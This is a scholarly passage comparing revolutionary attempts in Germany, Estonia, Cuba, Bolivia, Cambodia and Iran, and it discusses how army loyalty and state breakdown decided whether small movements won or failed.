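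Trotsky listed the German crisis of 1923 among the missed revolutions. The economy had collapsed, but the government could still print money for wages and send troops where it wanted. Even the army in Bavaria, whose commander was then defying Berlin, did not join Adolf Hitler's putsch in Munich that November, and the Bavarian police ended it with gunfire. Under the definition used here, economic collapse alone does not count as state breakdown.

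**Tallinn, December 1924.** The rising in Tallinn, then widely known as Reval, came closest to the method Malaparte published seven years later. Neuberg counts only 230 to 250 participants. The squads planned to attack many targets at once before dawn on 1 December, including barracks, the seat of government, railway stations and the post and telegraph office. The party hoped that a decisive first blow would bring the workers out. The squads briefly held a few buildings and killed the transport minister at a railway station. Soldiers and military cadets fought back, and troops had retaken the city by midday. According to the manual, workers took no large-scale action before, during or after the attack.

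Taking only the telephones and the trains would have worked for the squads only if the soldiers had stayed in their barracks. Someone who agreed with Malaparte could object that the squads wasted men on the barracks and the seat of government, but in Petrograd the Bolsheviks had spent months making sure that most of the soldiers would stay in their barracks.

A movement can even miss its opportunity by taking time for technical preparation. In February 1927 communists in Shanghai had some 300,000 workers on strike, but the party postponed its rising by two days to finish preparing. By the time the rising began on 21 February, government terror had driven half the strikers back to work, and the rising failed. The party tried again a month later, as the Nationalist army approached and the local warlord's troops retreated, and took the Chinese-administered parts of the city. But in April the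 Nationalist commander, Chiang Kai-shek, turned on the communists and killed large numbers of them.

### The guerrilla nucleus

In *Guerrilla Warfare* (1960), Ernesto "Che" Guevara, an Argentine doctor who became one of Fidel Castro's commanders in Cuba, drew three lessons from the Cuban victory: popular forces can defeat a regular army, the countryside is the place to fight in the poor countries of Latin America, and revolutionaries need not wait for all the conditions for revolution to exist, because "the insurrection can create them".

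The process begins when a few dozen fighters establish themselves in remote country. Guevara and the French writer Régis Debray called this first band the *foco*, or nucleus. Its survival alone humiliates the army. The fighters treat the peasants well and win small ambushes. The army retaliates against villages, which drives more people to the rebels, and each defeat makes soldiers less willing to fight for the government.

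Guevara's argument is better than Malaparte's. Malaparte thought that a skilled minority could beat a working state, which is a claim about w0. Guevara thought his nucleus would first wreck the army's morale, so his claim is mainly about b, the chance of breakdown, and a movement's power to raise it. If he was right, movements would have some control over their opportunities.

Guevara made an exception for governments that had come to power by some form of popular vote, "fraudulent or not", and kept up at least an appearance of legality. A guerrilla rising could not succeed against them, he wrote, because people had not yet exhausted peaceful means. His later writings gave this exception much less weight.

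### How Batista's army fell apart

Fulgencio Batista took power in Cuba in a coup in 1952. Castro landed from Mexico in December 1956 with 81 companions. The army killed, captured or scattered most of them within days, and perhaps twenty regrouped in the Sierra Maestra mountains in the east.

Some of Batista's forces had already turned against him in places the guerrillas had never reached. In April 1956, before the landing, the government uncovered a conspiracy of professional officers who resented promotion by favoritism. In September 1957 sailors at the Cienfuegos naval base mutinied with help from Castro's supporters in the town, and Batista had to use aircraft and tanks against them. In March 1958 the United States, his patron, suspended arms shipments. But most of the army still followed orders, and in April Castro's movement suffered a serious defeat when its general strike collapsed.

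Batista then sent about 10,000 soldiers into the Sierra Maestra against some 300 guerrillas. The offensive lasted from May to August 1958 and failed. Many of the soldiers were new recruits under officers promoted for loyalty, and whole units got lost, ran out of supplies or surrendered. Castro handed hundreds of prisoners over to the Red Cross unharmed. This was humane and also helped him militarily, since soldiers who expect good treatment surrender sooner. One major surrendered his battalion and later joined the rebels.

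Defection spread quickly from then on. Columns under Guevara and Camilo Cienfuegos marched west across the island through territory where army officers avoided confronting them. In late December General Eulogio Cantillo, the army's commander in the east, met Castro to discuss ending the war. In the city of Santa Clara, the troops on an armored train surrendered to Guevara's much smaller force. Batista fled in the early hours of 1 January 1959, and most of his army had never fought a serious battle. The rebels had by then perhaps 3,000 armed fighters, though the figure depends heavily on whether it includes people who joined in the last weeks.

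The guerrillas were also only part of the opposition. Urban networks supplied money, weapons and recruits, rival groups fought in other mountains, and much of the middle class wanted Batista gone. A broad coalition helped defeat Batista, and Castro's movement then took power.

### How the attempt in Bolivia failed

Guevara arrived in Bolivia in November 1966 with a group of experienced Cubans, planning to start a war that would spread across South America. He had about 50 fighters in all. Fighting began in March 1967, earlier than he intended, after the army discovered his camp. The guerrillas won several ambushes but split into two groups that never found each other again. The army destroyed the smaller group in August, captured Guevara on 8 October and shot him the next day.

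The Bolivian army performed badly at first but did not split, and an American team trained a new Ranger battalion, which captured Guevara. President René Barrientos had taken power in a coup in 1964 but won an election in 1966. Guevara's own book had ruled out starting a guerrilla war against a government that had come to power through some form of popular vote and kept at least an appearance of legality, so by his own rule he should not have started. Barrientos also had good relations with the peasant unions, and land reform after the 1952 revolution had already given many peasants the land that the guerrillas could have promised them. In his diary, Guevara repeatedly complained that no peasants were joining.

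Guevara's campaign in Bolivia is an imperfect test of whether opportunity matters, because it was also badly organized. He chose a thinly populated area, quarrelled with the leader of the Bolivian Communist Party over who would command, and lost radio contact with his supporters in the cities. A better-run campaign might have lasted longer, as several did elsewhere in Latin America, but it is hard to see how it would have reached La Paz while the army held together.

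The table gives rough ratios for the attempts. The Hamburg row uses the city's own population and police, and the other rows use national totals.

| Attempt | Committed people | Inhabitants per person | Soldiers or police per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, March 1921 | 350,000 party members | 180 | 0.3 | Crushed in about two weeks |
| Hamburg, October 1923 | 300 fighters | 3,500 | 17 | Crushed in two to three days |
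| Tallinn, December 1924 | 230 to 250 fighters | 4,600 | perhaps 60 | Crushed in hours |
| Cuba, December 1956 | 82 fighters | 80,000 | several hundred | Survived |
| Cuba, December 1958 | perhaps 3,000 fighters | 2,300 | 13 | Took power |
| Bolivia, 1967 | about 50 fighters | 80,000 | perhaps 300 | Destroyed in seven months |

The figures mix party members with fighters, so they support only coarse comparisons. Even so, relative numbers were a poor guide to which movements won. The German communists had about three members for every soldier and lost, while the Bolsheviks had fewer than one for every twenty soldiers and won. Castro's landing party was about as outnumbered as Guevara's band in Bolivia, but Castro won and Guevara lost.

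### What set the winners apart

The sociologist Timothy Wickham-Crowley compared more than two dozen guerrilla movements in *Guerrillas and Revolution in Latin America* (1992). Only two took power, in Cuba in 1959 and in Nicaragua in 1979. He looked for a combination of conditions that both winners shared and no loser had in full. Peasant support and military strength were among them, but several losing movements had both, including those in El Salvador and Guatemala. Both winners also fought a dictator who treated the state and its army as his own property, and in both countries the United States had withdrawn its support from him.

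Goodwin (2001), in *No Other Way Out*, reached a similar conclusion by studying failures alongside successes. One of his cases was Honduras, which produced no strong revolutionary movement even though its people were at least as badly off as those of its neighbors. He lists only three major social revolutions in Latin America from 1959 to 1989: Cuba, Nicaragua and Grenada. In Grenada, a few dozen armed men took power in a morning, without a guerrilla war.

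Goodwin argues, in part, that some dictators exclude even the rich from political influence, which gives businessmen and landowners little reason to defend them. Where state offices belong to the ruler's personal clients, the regime and the state also become hard to tell apart, so the fall of one can bring down the other. An army can still have a purpose after an elected president loses office. Cuba fits this explanation well, because Batista's officers owed their careers to him and had nothing left to defend once he fled.

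Personal dictatorship alone did not make a state easy to overthrow. In June 1959 about 200 exiles, with Cuban help, landed in the Dominican Republic to remove Rafael Trujillo, whose rule was at least as personal as Batista's. His forces stayed loyal and destroyed the expedition within weeks. Cuba is also hard to compare with later cases, because Castro's victory alarmed the United States and the region's armies, which spent the 1960s preparing to fight guerrillas. Some later risings may have failed more because of that preparation than because the states were already strong.

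### Armies, and whether Cuba refutes the claim

The English writer Katharine Chorley argued in *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943) that, as a general rule, rebels cannot expect to beat a professional army that uses its full strength against them, so the army's attitude decides the outcome. She thought defeat in war was the most powerful cause of an army's disintegration, with Russia as the obvious example.

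The sociologist Diana Russell tested this rule in *Rebellion, Revolution, and Armed Force* (1974), partly to find out what a rebellion in South Africa would need. She scored the disloyalty of the armed forces in fourteen mass rebellions of the twentieth century, seven successful and seven not. The scale measured how serious the disloyalty was (from reluctance up to fighting for the rebels), how early it appeared, and how much of the forces it affected. No rebellion in her sample succeeded against forces that remained loyal. Some disloyalty also occurred in failed rebellions, so it did not guarantee victory.

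Russell's sample can't show how often rebellions succeed, because she chose the proportion of successful ones herself. It has only fourteen cases, and the person scoring an army's loyalty already knows who won, which could bias the scores. Her measure of timing helps a little, because it separates early disloyalty from desertion in the last days.

Cuba was one of her seven successes, and its army became disloyal mostly in the last five months of Batista's rule. The case supports the claim if breakdown only has to come before the seizure, because Batista could no longer rely on his army when he fled. But if opportunity has to lie outside the movement's control, Cuba is evidence against the claim. The army was paid and mostly obedient when Castro landed, and the failure of its offensive against his guerrillas did more than any other event to break it. The same number of less capable guerrillas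 would probably have lost in the summer of 1958, and Batista might then have lasted for years.

In the formula, the third term was large for Cuba because organization raised b. It was not large for Bolivia or the Dominican Republic, although bands there used much the same method. The reason seems to be that Batista's forces were already divided, as the officers' conspiracy and the naval mutiny showed, while Barrientos's and Trujillo's forces did not split under attack. The Cuban guerrillas probably turned an existing weakness into a breakdown, and there is little evidence that they could have done the same to a sound army. Guevara wrongly assumed that any determined band could produce such a weakness.

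## Cambodia, 1970–1975

Unlike Cuba's army, which was already divided when Castro's guerrillas began fighting it, Cambodia's army obeyed orders in early 1970, though it was poorly trained. The local communists had made little headway against it, but five years later they captured the capital. In between, a coup removed Cambodia's ruler and the country became a battlefield for the North Vietnamese army and the US air force, so it is hard to say how much of the state's collapse the communists caused themselves.

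Prince Norodom Sihanouk had dominated Cambodian politics since before independence from France in 1953. He kept the country formally neutral in the Vietnam War but let North Vietnam have bases near the border and bring in supplies through a Cambodian port. He called the local communists the Khmer Rouge, or "red Khmers", and his police hunted them. By the late 1960s most of their leaders had fled to the forests, including Saloth Sar, a former schoolteacher who later took the name Pol Pot.

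### From a thousand guerrillas to an army

On 18 March 1970, while Sihanouk was abroad, the National Assembly voted to remove him. His prime minister, General Lon Nol, took charge of what became the Khmer Republic. Days earlier the government had ordered Vietnamese communist troops to leave the country, but on 29 March they attacked instead. The most detailed account from the losing side is *The Khmer Republic at War and the Final Collapse* (Sutsakhan 1980), which the republic's last head of state wrote for the US Army. Sutsakhan estimates that about 50,000 Vietnamese communist troops were in Cambodia by 1969. The Cambodian army had fewer than 35,000 men, and many of its units had spent years building roads and dykes. By May the government had lost control of the four northeastern provinces.

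The Khmer Rouge played little part in this. They had begun an armed uprising against Sihanouk in 1968, but two years later it had not threatened any city. *Making More Enemies than We Kill?* (Owen and Kiernan, 2015) puts their strength at possibly 1,000 guerrillas when heavy US bombing began in 1969, and other estimates for early 1970 run to several thousand.

From Beijing, Sihanouk then announced a united front against Lon Nol with the communists he had been hunting, and called on Cambodians to join the resistance. Many peasants revered him, and when crowds in Kompong Cham province protested against his removal, soldiers fired on them. On paper he headed the front, with the communist Khieu Samphan as defense minister. Saloth Sar appeared in the published list of leaders as one of three vice presidents of the military command.

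The North Vietnamese did most of the fighting and handed the territory they took to officials of the front. They also set up training centers for Cambodian recruits and placed the graduates in North Vietnamese units until they judged them ready to operate separately. According to Sutsakhan, the Cambodians served mainly as auxiliaries until 1972, then fought in battalions and regiments that included Vietnamese cadres, and did not have their own divisions until mid-1974.

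| Date | Fighters | Inhabitants per fighter | Government soldiers on paper per fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 to early 1970 | possibly 1,000 (Owen and Kiernan) | 7,000 | 35 |
| End of 1970 | 12,000 to 15,000 (Sutsakhan) | 470 to 580 | 7 to 9 |
| 1972 | 35,000 to 40,000 (Sutsakhan) | 175 to 200 | about 6 |
| April 1975 | about 68,000 (a common later estimate) | 110 | about 4 |

The ratios assume a population of 7 million, rising to 7.5 million by 1975. The figures for 1970 and 1972 cover the whole front, including Sihanouk's followers, but not the North Vietnamese. Owen and Kiernan also give more than 200,000 for 1973, but that figure includes militia, most of whom would have stayed near their villages.

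In two years of rebellion against Sihanouk, the same leaders, with the same ideas, had gathered perhaps a thousand fighters. Within nine months of the 1970 coup, as the table shows, the front had at least twelve times as many. The party had not become much better organized in the meantime, so the growth must have come mostly from Sihanouk's name and the Vietnamese army.

### Chenla II

Lon Nol tried to win back the countryside with large offensives along the main roads. The biggest, Chenla II, began on 20 August 1971 and aimed to reopen Route 6, which runs north from near Phnom Penh to Kompong Thom. His staff officers objected that the column would be long, thin and open to attack from the side, and that the army would have to reuse tired units.

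The first phase went well. Lon Nol's forces, advancing from north and south, met on 5 October, and he issued an order of the day claiming that four enemy regiments were practically out of action. On the night of 26 October the North Vietnamese 9th Division and two other regiments attacked the road, overran one battalion and cut the column into pieces. By early December Lon Nol's army had lost the men and equipment of roughly ten battalions and the equipment of ten more. When Sutsakhan visited one of the bases to which the survivors had retreated, he found soldiers and officers asleep, with no sense of duty left. HistoryNet also describes an army that had lost its best troops and had still not recovered at the start of 1972.

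The North Vietnamese army destroyed the Cambodian government's best units before the Khmer Rouge could field regiments of their own. While preparing to invade South Vietnam, it withdrew most of its combat units from Cambodia during 1972 and early 1973. The Khmer Rouge then had to finish the war themselves.

### An army on paper

The republic had money and volunteers at first. Students and other young people rushed to enlist in the spring of 1970, and the army grew from under 35,000 to 110,000 by June. Lon Nol wanted 210,000 by August, and in 1971 he asked the United States to help him build a force of 600,000, about one Cambodian in twelve.

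The army grew faster than anyone could train it. Recruits, known as "24-hour soldiers", got a few weeks of instruction and left for the front in requisitioned civilian trucks. Commanders created new battalions by splitting old ones in half and filling out both halves with new recruits. In July 1972 Cambodian and American officers agreed on a structure of 202 infantry battalions, and the army kept adding battalions it could not equip.

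Some soldiers on the Cambodian army's rolls did not exist. Commanders drew pay and rice for the number of men they reported, so they could profit by reporting too many or by keeping dead men and deserters on the roll. Afghan commanders later collected pay in the same way. Sutsakhan admits that Cambodian officers "stole" places in this way and compares the effect to inflation, though he gives no number. According to press reports from late 1972, the government conceded that it might at times have been paying as many as 100,000 nonexistent soldiers. That would be about two in five of the 250,000 men the army had set as its ceiling for 1973. Congress had barred American advisers from the Cambodian army and limited official US personnel in the country to 200, so few outsiders could count the troops.

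From 1972 to 1974, by Sutsakhan's account, soldiers' pay came late or stopped, rice ran short, and promotions went to favorites. The British journalist William Shawcross, in *Sideshow* (1979), described officers who sold supplies, some of which reached the enemy. Sutsakhan is less specific, but he writes of a class of Cambodians who used the war to enrich themselves.

The effects were visible in how troops behaved in the field. In April 1973 they abandoned a town on the southern approach to Phnom Penh that was not under attack. In January 1974 a battalion southwest of the capital withdrew without orders, neighboring units followed, and within a day much of a division's front had moved back behind a river. At least two battalion commanders were absent during the withdrawal. The high command had to send in units from other divisions to restore the line.

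Other units fought hard. In September 1973 the Khmer Rouge broke into Kompong Cham, a provincial capital, but reinforcements, some brought by river, drove them out in two weeks. The army also retook Oudong, north of Phnom Penh, in July 1974. Sutsakhan's casualty figures for the Oudong campaign (1,366 enemy dead against 104 of his own side) are hard to believe from an army that was losing the war, and he spent most of 1972 to 1974 abroad as a diplomat. But the government did recover both towns. It could not reliably pay or count its soldiers in those years, but it could still move brigades around the country and win battles.

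### Did the bombing recruit for the Khmer Rouge?

The United States bombed Cambodia from 1969 until 15 August 1973, when Congress made it stop. About half the tonnage fell in the last six months, as the Khmer Rouge closed in on Phnom Penh. The most contested question about the war is whether the bombing created more guerrillas than it killed.

The tonnage of the US bombing campaign was in dispute for some years. In 2006, in The Walrus, Owen and Kiernan published a total of 2,756,941 tons from US Air Force records, about five times the 539,129 tons that Shawcross had given in 1979. They revised their figure to around 500,000 tons in 2010, after the anthropologist Holly High and her colleagues had found that every bomb-load weight in one of the two Pentagon databases ended in zero. High's team concluded that these weights were in effect ten times too high, and when they divided them by ten,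 the totals matched published figures for other campaigns.

Owen and Kiernan accepted the correction but asked why a tenfold error had inflated their total only about fivefold. One likely reason is that the error affected only one of the databases. Even the corrected figure is about three times the tonnage that US aircraft dropped on Japan in the Second World War. Kiernan estimated in 1989 that the bombing had killed between 50,000 and 150,000 people.

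The case that US bombing drove Khmer Rouge recruitment rests partly on timing, since the movement grew enormously during the bombing. Survivors also told Kiernan, a historian who interviewed hundreds of Cambodians, that people joined after raids killed their relatives. He found a May 1973 CIA report that Khmer Rouge cadres in the south were using B-52 damage as the main theme of their propaganda, with some success among refugees and in areas that had been hit. In *The Pol Pot Regime* he calls US destabilization of Cambodia probably the most important single factor in Pol Pot's rise.

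The argument from timing is the weakest of these, because several other things happened in the same years. The front's biggest proportional growth came in 1970, long before the heaviest raids. Sihanouk's appeal and the Vietnamese occupation of the east both date from then and could account for most of it. The later totals also don't measure support, since the Khmer Rouge drafted young people in the areas they held. Refugees poured into the government's towns, and Sutsakhan noticed that nearly all of them were old people, women, children and the wounded. He suspected the enemy was sending the government people it would have to feed. They may have been fleeing bombs and forced labor, but in either case most of the young men had stayed behind or could not leave.

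The bombing also prolonged the republic's survival. David Chandler, Pol Pot's biographer, concludes in *Brother Number One* that the 1973 raids broke the encirclement of Phnom Penh, as the Americans intended, but also sped up the collapse of rural society. Sutsakhan similarly reports that in July 1973 the army lost ground on the southern approach until US aircraft stabilized the front. Craig Etcheson, a historian of the movement, accepts that US intervention brought it recruits but doubts that this was a primary cause of its victory.

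Owen and Kiernan argue that the American bombing drove the Vietnamese communists deeper into Cambodia and into closer contact with the Khmer Rouge. Sutsakhan makes a similar argument about the American and South Vietnamese ground invasion of May and June 1970. He writes that the Vietnamese communists knew the Americans would leave in 60 days, so they avoided battle and set up new bases farther inside the country.

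Better evidence comes from South Vietnam, where Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) compared bombed and unbombed hamlets and found that bombing tended to shift control towards the insurgents. Nobody has published a comparable study of Cambodia. The bombing probably helped the Khmer Rouge recruit in the places it hit, but also postponed their victory by killing their soldiers around Phnom Penh. They would have lost without the bombing only if support from Sihanouk and the Vietnamese had not been enough.

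### The siege

The republic lasted another 20 months after the bombing stopped, though most observers at the time predicted that it would fall at once. US military aid rose from $131 million in the 1973 fiscal year to $414 million in 1974. Ammunition made up 87 percent of the 1974 aid, or about $360 million, compared with roughly $80 million in 1972. The army was replacing American bombs with its own shellfire, and almost all the shells came from abroad.

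Most of Phnom Penh's supplies came by ship up the Mekong from South Vietnam. The Khmer Rouge tried and failed to close the river in the spring of 1973, when the government army at one point held only about 30 percent of the banks. Five convoys still reached the capital in December 1974. In January 1975 the Khmer Rouge attacked along the river and the road beside it, and this time they mined the channel. From mid-February the city depended on an American airlift into an airport hit by 30 to 40 rockets and shells a day.

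Neak Luong, the army's main base on the river, fell on 1 April. Lon Nol left the country the same day, hoping his absence would make a ceasefire possible. The last reserves, hastily formed from former provincial guards, went north and scattered within hours. The US embassy evacuated on 12 April. Two days later the supply flights ended, and a government pilot bombed the general staff's headquarters, killing seven people. The airport fell on 15 April.

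Sutsakhan, who had taken command of the army in March, blames the US Congress for refusing extra money that spring. He thinks that as little as $50 million might have turned the battle. This is doubtful, because he also writes that when he accepted the command he saw the republic as a sick man whom medicine could probably no longer help. Congress had also not cut off aid entirely. The president said that deliveries would continue from money already approved, but by mid-April the army had lost the river and the airport through which they came.

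On the morning of 17 April a general went on the radio to ask the troops to raise white flags. A Khmer Rouge fighter interrupted him to say that the Khmer Rouge had come as victors, not to negotiate.

### How far Cambodia fits the claim

The claim fits the period up to March 1970 very well. The Khmer Rouge had leaders, a party and a rebellion under way, but they made almost no progress against a state that still worked. Their chance of winning against such a state (w0 in the formula) was close to zero, and a few thousand more cadres would probably not have changed that. The coup and the Vietnamese attack, neither of which they controlled, gave them their opening.

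The claim fits less well after that. In 1970 the republic had lost provinces, but its soldiers were paid and willing to fight. It broke down over the next five years, and several parties share the responsibility. The North Vietnamese destroyed its best units, and Lon Nol recruited more soldiers than the army could train or count. Pay was already late and payrolls were already false when the Khmer Rouge began their first big offensive against the capital in 1973, so the movement did not start the decline.

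The Khmer Rouge did finish off the republic, and that took real organization. A movement that could only ambush patrols would have left the republic weak but standing, as it was in mid-1974, when the government held Phnom Penh and most of the provincial capitals. The Khmer Rouge had to replace the Vietnamese divisions in the field, take heavy losses under the bombing, keep an army around the capital through two more dry seasons, and close the Mekong, which they had failed to do two years before. In the formula's terms, they raised b, the chance of breakdown, though others, including a foreign army on their side, had already raised it a great deal.

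Few soldiers in Cambodia changed sides, unlike in Russia and Cuba. Units fled, deserted or were overrun, and many of those around Phnom Penh fought until they ran out of ammunition. The Khmer Rouge won mainly by cutting off supplies and wearing the army down.

Organization also determined which part of the front took power. Sihanouk was far more popular than the communists, and units loyal to him fought on the same side. But according to Sutsakhan, Khmer Rouge cadres held most of the lower posts from early on. They gradually removed the Sihanoukists, along with most of the Cambodian communists who had trained in Hanoi. During 1974 and 1975 the factions' separate leaflets disappeared, and only one line of propaganda remained. Like the Socialist Revolutionaries in Russia, Sihanouk had a wider following than his rivals but too few people in the places where power was changing hands.

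### Ruling with few cadres

By a common estimate, the Communist Party had about 14,000 members in April 1975, or about one for every 540 inhabitants and one for every 18 soldiers on the republic's rolls. Relative to population, the party was about as small as the Bolsheviks were in October 1917. But the Bolsheviks kept cities, money and much of the old civil service, while the Khmer Rouge abolished most of what a civil service would have administered.

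Within days of their victory, the Khmer Rouge emptied Phnom Penh, where the war had swollen the population to around 2 million, and marched its people into the countryside. They executed many of the Khmer Republic's officers and officials, abolished money and markets, and closed most schools. Families worked in cooperatives and, before long, ate in communal kitchens. A few cadres and young soldiers could control a village because they controlled its food, and anyone who left had nowhere else to eat. They gave orders in the name of Angkar, "the Organization", and the Communist Party did not publicly acknowledge its existence until September 1977.

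Elizabeth Becker, who had covered the war for *The Washington Post*, was one of the few Western journalists the Khmer Rouge let into Cambodia. She travelled under guard in December 1978 and later described the visit in *When the War Was Over*. By the time of her visit, between 1.5 and 2 million people had died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease.

The leaders also turned on their own few cadres. In *Voices from S-21*, Chandler shows that most prisoners in the central interrogation center came from the regime's own ranks. A purge of the eastern zone in 1978 drove some survivors into Vietnam. Vietnam invaded that December, planning to install a government led by some of these defectors. It took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979, less than four years after the Khmer Rouge had captured the city.

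## Iran, 1978–1983, and the revision of breakdown theory

On 11 February 1979, the commanders of Iran's armed forces declared that they would not take sides between the government and its opponents, and the monarchy fell. The military had 413,000 men on paper, plenty of money and modern weapons, and had not lost a war. The best-known scholarly account of how states break down, published that year, did not fit Iran.

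### Skocpol's theory before Iran

Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) compares the revolutions of France, Russia and China. In her account, each began when an old monarchy came under pressure from stronger foreign rivals. The ruler needed more revenue and a better army, but a landed upper class had enough influence inside the state to block the necessary taxes and reforms. Deadlock or a lost war then wrecked the administration and the army. Once officials and soldiers could no longer keep the peasants down, villages organized enough to act together seized land and attacked landlords. Revolutionary parties became important only afterwards, when they built a new state.

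The order of events matters for the claim about opportunity because, if Skocpol was right, revolutionaries do not cause the breakdown they benefit from. She quoted the American abolitionist Wendell Phillips: "Revolutions are not made; they come." Goodwin has complained that readers exaggerate this part of her argument. She meant that no single group deliberately brought about these revolutions, and she never claimed that people's actions were unimportant.

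Skocpol also looked at crises that did not end in social revolution. Prussia and Japan both faced severe foreign pressure, but their officials pushed reforms through because no landed class could stop them. She limited the theory to large agrarian monarchies that had never been colonies. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz later used that limit to answer Geddes, arguing that the Latin American countries Geddes had used fell outside it and that the theory held up in a wider set of cases within it.

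### What did not fit

Iran in the 1970s had no obvious fiscal crisis. Its oil income grew from less than $34 million in 1953 to nearly $5 billion in 1973 and more than $20 billion in 1977, according to Abrahamian's *Structural Causes of the Iranian Revolution* (1980). The shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, paid his officers generously and gave them subsidized housing and shops. No foreign army threatened him, and the United States was his patron. The landed class could not block him, since he had forced through land reform in the 1960s.

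Skocpol (1982), in *Rentier state and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution*, soon acknowledged that Iran did not fit her theory easily and listed three anomalies. The revolution seemed to result from modernization that had gone too fast, a kind of explanation she had rejected. An army and police force of more than 300,000 had become useless even though Iran had not been defeated in war or pressured from abroad. And if any revolution had ever been "deliberately 'made' by a mass-based social movement", she wrote, this was it.

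Peasants were also absent from the revolution. Nikki Keddie, a historian of Iran, pointed out in *Iranian Revolutions in Comparative Perspective* that both of the country's modern revolutions, the constitutional revolution of 1905–11 and that of 1978–79, were urban, although scholars had supposed that a mass revolution in modern cities could not succeed without peasant support.

Abrahamian argues that the revolution happened because the economy changed and the political system did not. After Britain and the United States engineered the coup of 1953, the shah destroyed the labor unions, the professional associations and the independent parties. He left the bazaars alone until 1975. These old trading quarters had about 250,000 shopkeepers, who controlled as much as two thirds of retail trade and still had their own guilds and close ties to the clergy. The shah then founded a single party, the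 Resurgence Party, which dissolved the guilds and blamed shopkeepers for inflation. Special courts jailed about 8,000 traders, banished 23,000 from their home towns and fined as many as 200,000.

The regime made enemies by doing this, but it had not broken down in the sense used here, because its inspectors and judges were very effective.

### The army from January 1978 to February 1979

On 7 January 1978 a government newspaper insulted Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric who had lived in exile since the 1960s for opposing the shah. Seminary students protested in Qom, the center of religious learning, and on 9 January police fired on them and killed six. These were the first shootings. Shi'a Muslims hold a second mourning ceremony forty days after a death, and on that day for the Qom dead, crowds in Tabriz overwhelmed the police. The government sent in the army against civilians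 for the first time since 1963, and soldiers killed six people and wounded more than a hundred.

Several more rounds of mourning, protest and shooting followed. *Iran's Islamic Revolution*, Eisenstadt's study for the US National Defense University, describes an army that had prepared for foreign wars since 1963, had neither training nor equipment for controlling crowds, and used either little force or far too much.

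On 7 September the shah declared martial law, and the next day troops fired on a crowd in Tehran. Eisenstadt puts the dead in the hundreds. Emadeddin Baghi, who worked from the Islamic Republic's own records of its martyrs, later counted 88. Estimates for the whole revolution also differ. Eisenstadt reports figures from 700 to 10,000. Smith, an American officer, gives more than 5,000 in *Where Was The Shah's Army*, and Baghi gives about 2,800. Whichever count is right, soldiers were still obeying orders to shoot in September. Newspapers, parliament and the shah then criticized them for it, which hurt morale.

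Strikes in the autumn did more damage to the government than the marches had. Oil workers, only about 30,000 people, cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to around 1.5 million by early November. Output recovered for a while under a military government, then fell at the end of December below what Iran consumed. Civil servants, bank staff, customs officers and power workers also stopped work, so the state was losing the people who ran it even though it had enormous reserves of money.

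The largest marches came on 10 and 11 December, the holiest days of the Shi'a year. More than 10 percent of the population took part, according to an estimate by the sociologist Charles Kurzman, quoted in Yee's (2010) review of his book *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*. On 11 December, conscripts at the Lavisan barracks in Tehran killed more than a dozen officers. Mutinies followed elsewhere, and commanders began keeping units in barracks because they did not trust them in the streets. But as late as 28 December, a reporter whose recollections The Washington Institute published saw army rangers open fire on several thousand demonstrators, mostly over their heads.

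The opposition tried to win over the soldiers. Demonstrators gave them flowers, and activists gave deserters civilian clothes and the fare home. Clerics passed on Khomeini's rulings giving the opposition religious approval and warned that men who had shed blood would be punished later. Most conscripts came from peasant families or the urban poor and had much in common with the crowds. The air force's technicians resented the government for extending their contracts against their will while civilian firms were offering better pay.

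Nobody has a reliable total for desertions. Histories often repeat a figure of about 1,000 a day for the last weeks. If that is right and it lasted a month, the army of 285,000 lost roughly a tenth of its men, a serious loss but far below Russia's in 1917. The larger problem was that commanders did not know which of the remaining soldiers would obey.

The shah left Iran on 16 January 1979, after appointing Shahpour Bakhtiar, an old opponent, as prime minister. He had required every service chief to report to him alone, forbidden them to meet to make plans, and approved troop movements himself. With him gone, the service chiefs could not agree whether to support Bakhtiar, join the opposition or stage a coup. An American general, Robert Huyser, had been sent to keep them behind Bakhtiar, and according to Eisenstadt they mainly wanted him to tell them what to do.

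Khomeini returned on 1 February to a crowd that Eisenstadt puts at more than 3 million, and four days later named a rival government under Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal. On the night of 9 February, the Imperial Guard attacked a Tehran base where air force technicians had declared their support for Khomeini. Guerrilla groups and civilians joined the technicians, emptied the armories and beat the Guard in two days of fighting. The military commanders then declared neutrality and ordered their troops back to base.

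### The movement that toppled the shah was not small

If 10 percent of Iran's nearly 35 million people marched, there were about 3.5 million marchers, more than eight for each man in the armed forces. They included bazaar traders, students, clerks, oil workers, secular liberals, communists and the devout. Vakili-Zad's *Organization, Leadership and Revolution* also describes wide support from secular and traditional groups. By the definition used for the other cases, this was a mass movement, so it doesn't count as a victory of a few cadres over a state.

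| Group | People | Inhabitants per person | Soldiers on paper per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marchers, December 1978 | more than 3.5 million | fewer than 10 | about 0.1 |
| Clergy of all ranks, 1978 | 90,000 (Abrahamian) | 390 | 4.6 |
| Revolutionary Guards, mid-1980 | perhaps 25,000 | 1,500 | about 10 |

The second row is a very loose upper limit on the number of Khomeini's cadres before the revolution. Abrahamian's total consists mostly of village preachers, prayer leaders and organizers of religious processions, whose number nobody knew. Many of them wanted nothing to do with politics, and some took government money. The third row describes an armed force that formed only after the monarchy fell, so it belongs to the struggle over who would control the state afterward.

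### Skocpol's revision

Skocpol responded in 1982 by revising her account of what had made the state vulnerable. She called the shah's Iran a rentier state, one that lives on income from abroad, here oil, and does not need to tax its own people. Such a government can ignore every class in the country, but no class depends on it enough to fight for it, and when the oil boom falters its subjects blame the ruler directly. She gave the role that peasant villages had played in her earlier theory to the bazaars and their mosques, urban communities with their own money and leaders. Shi'a Islam gave them a means of communication and a story that made defying soldiers an honor, the death of Hussein, the Prophet's grandson, at the hands of an unjust ruler in 680. A later study, *A Social Revolution in the Name of a Religion*, interprets her as also giving weight to popular hopes for the return of the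 Twelfth Imam, the messiah of Iranian Shi'ism.

She still held to the idea of breakdown, writing that culture and networks could sustain the making of a revolution when "a vulnerable state" faced groups with solidarity and resources of their own. But this vulnerability is much harder to detect in advance than that of France or Russia, where an observer could see the debts and the lost battles. Like Iran, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait lived on oil and had few classes that depended on the government, but neither state fell.

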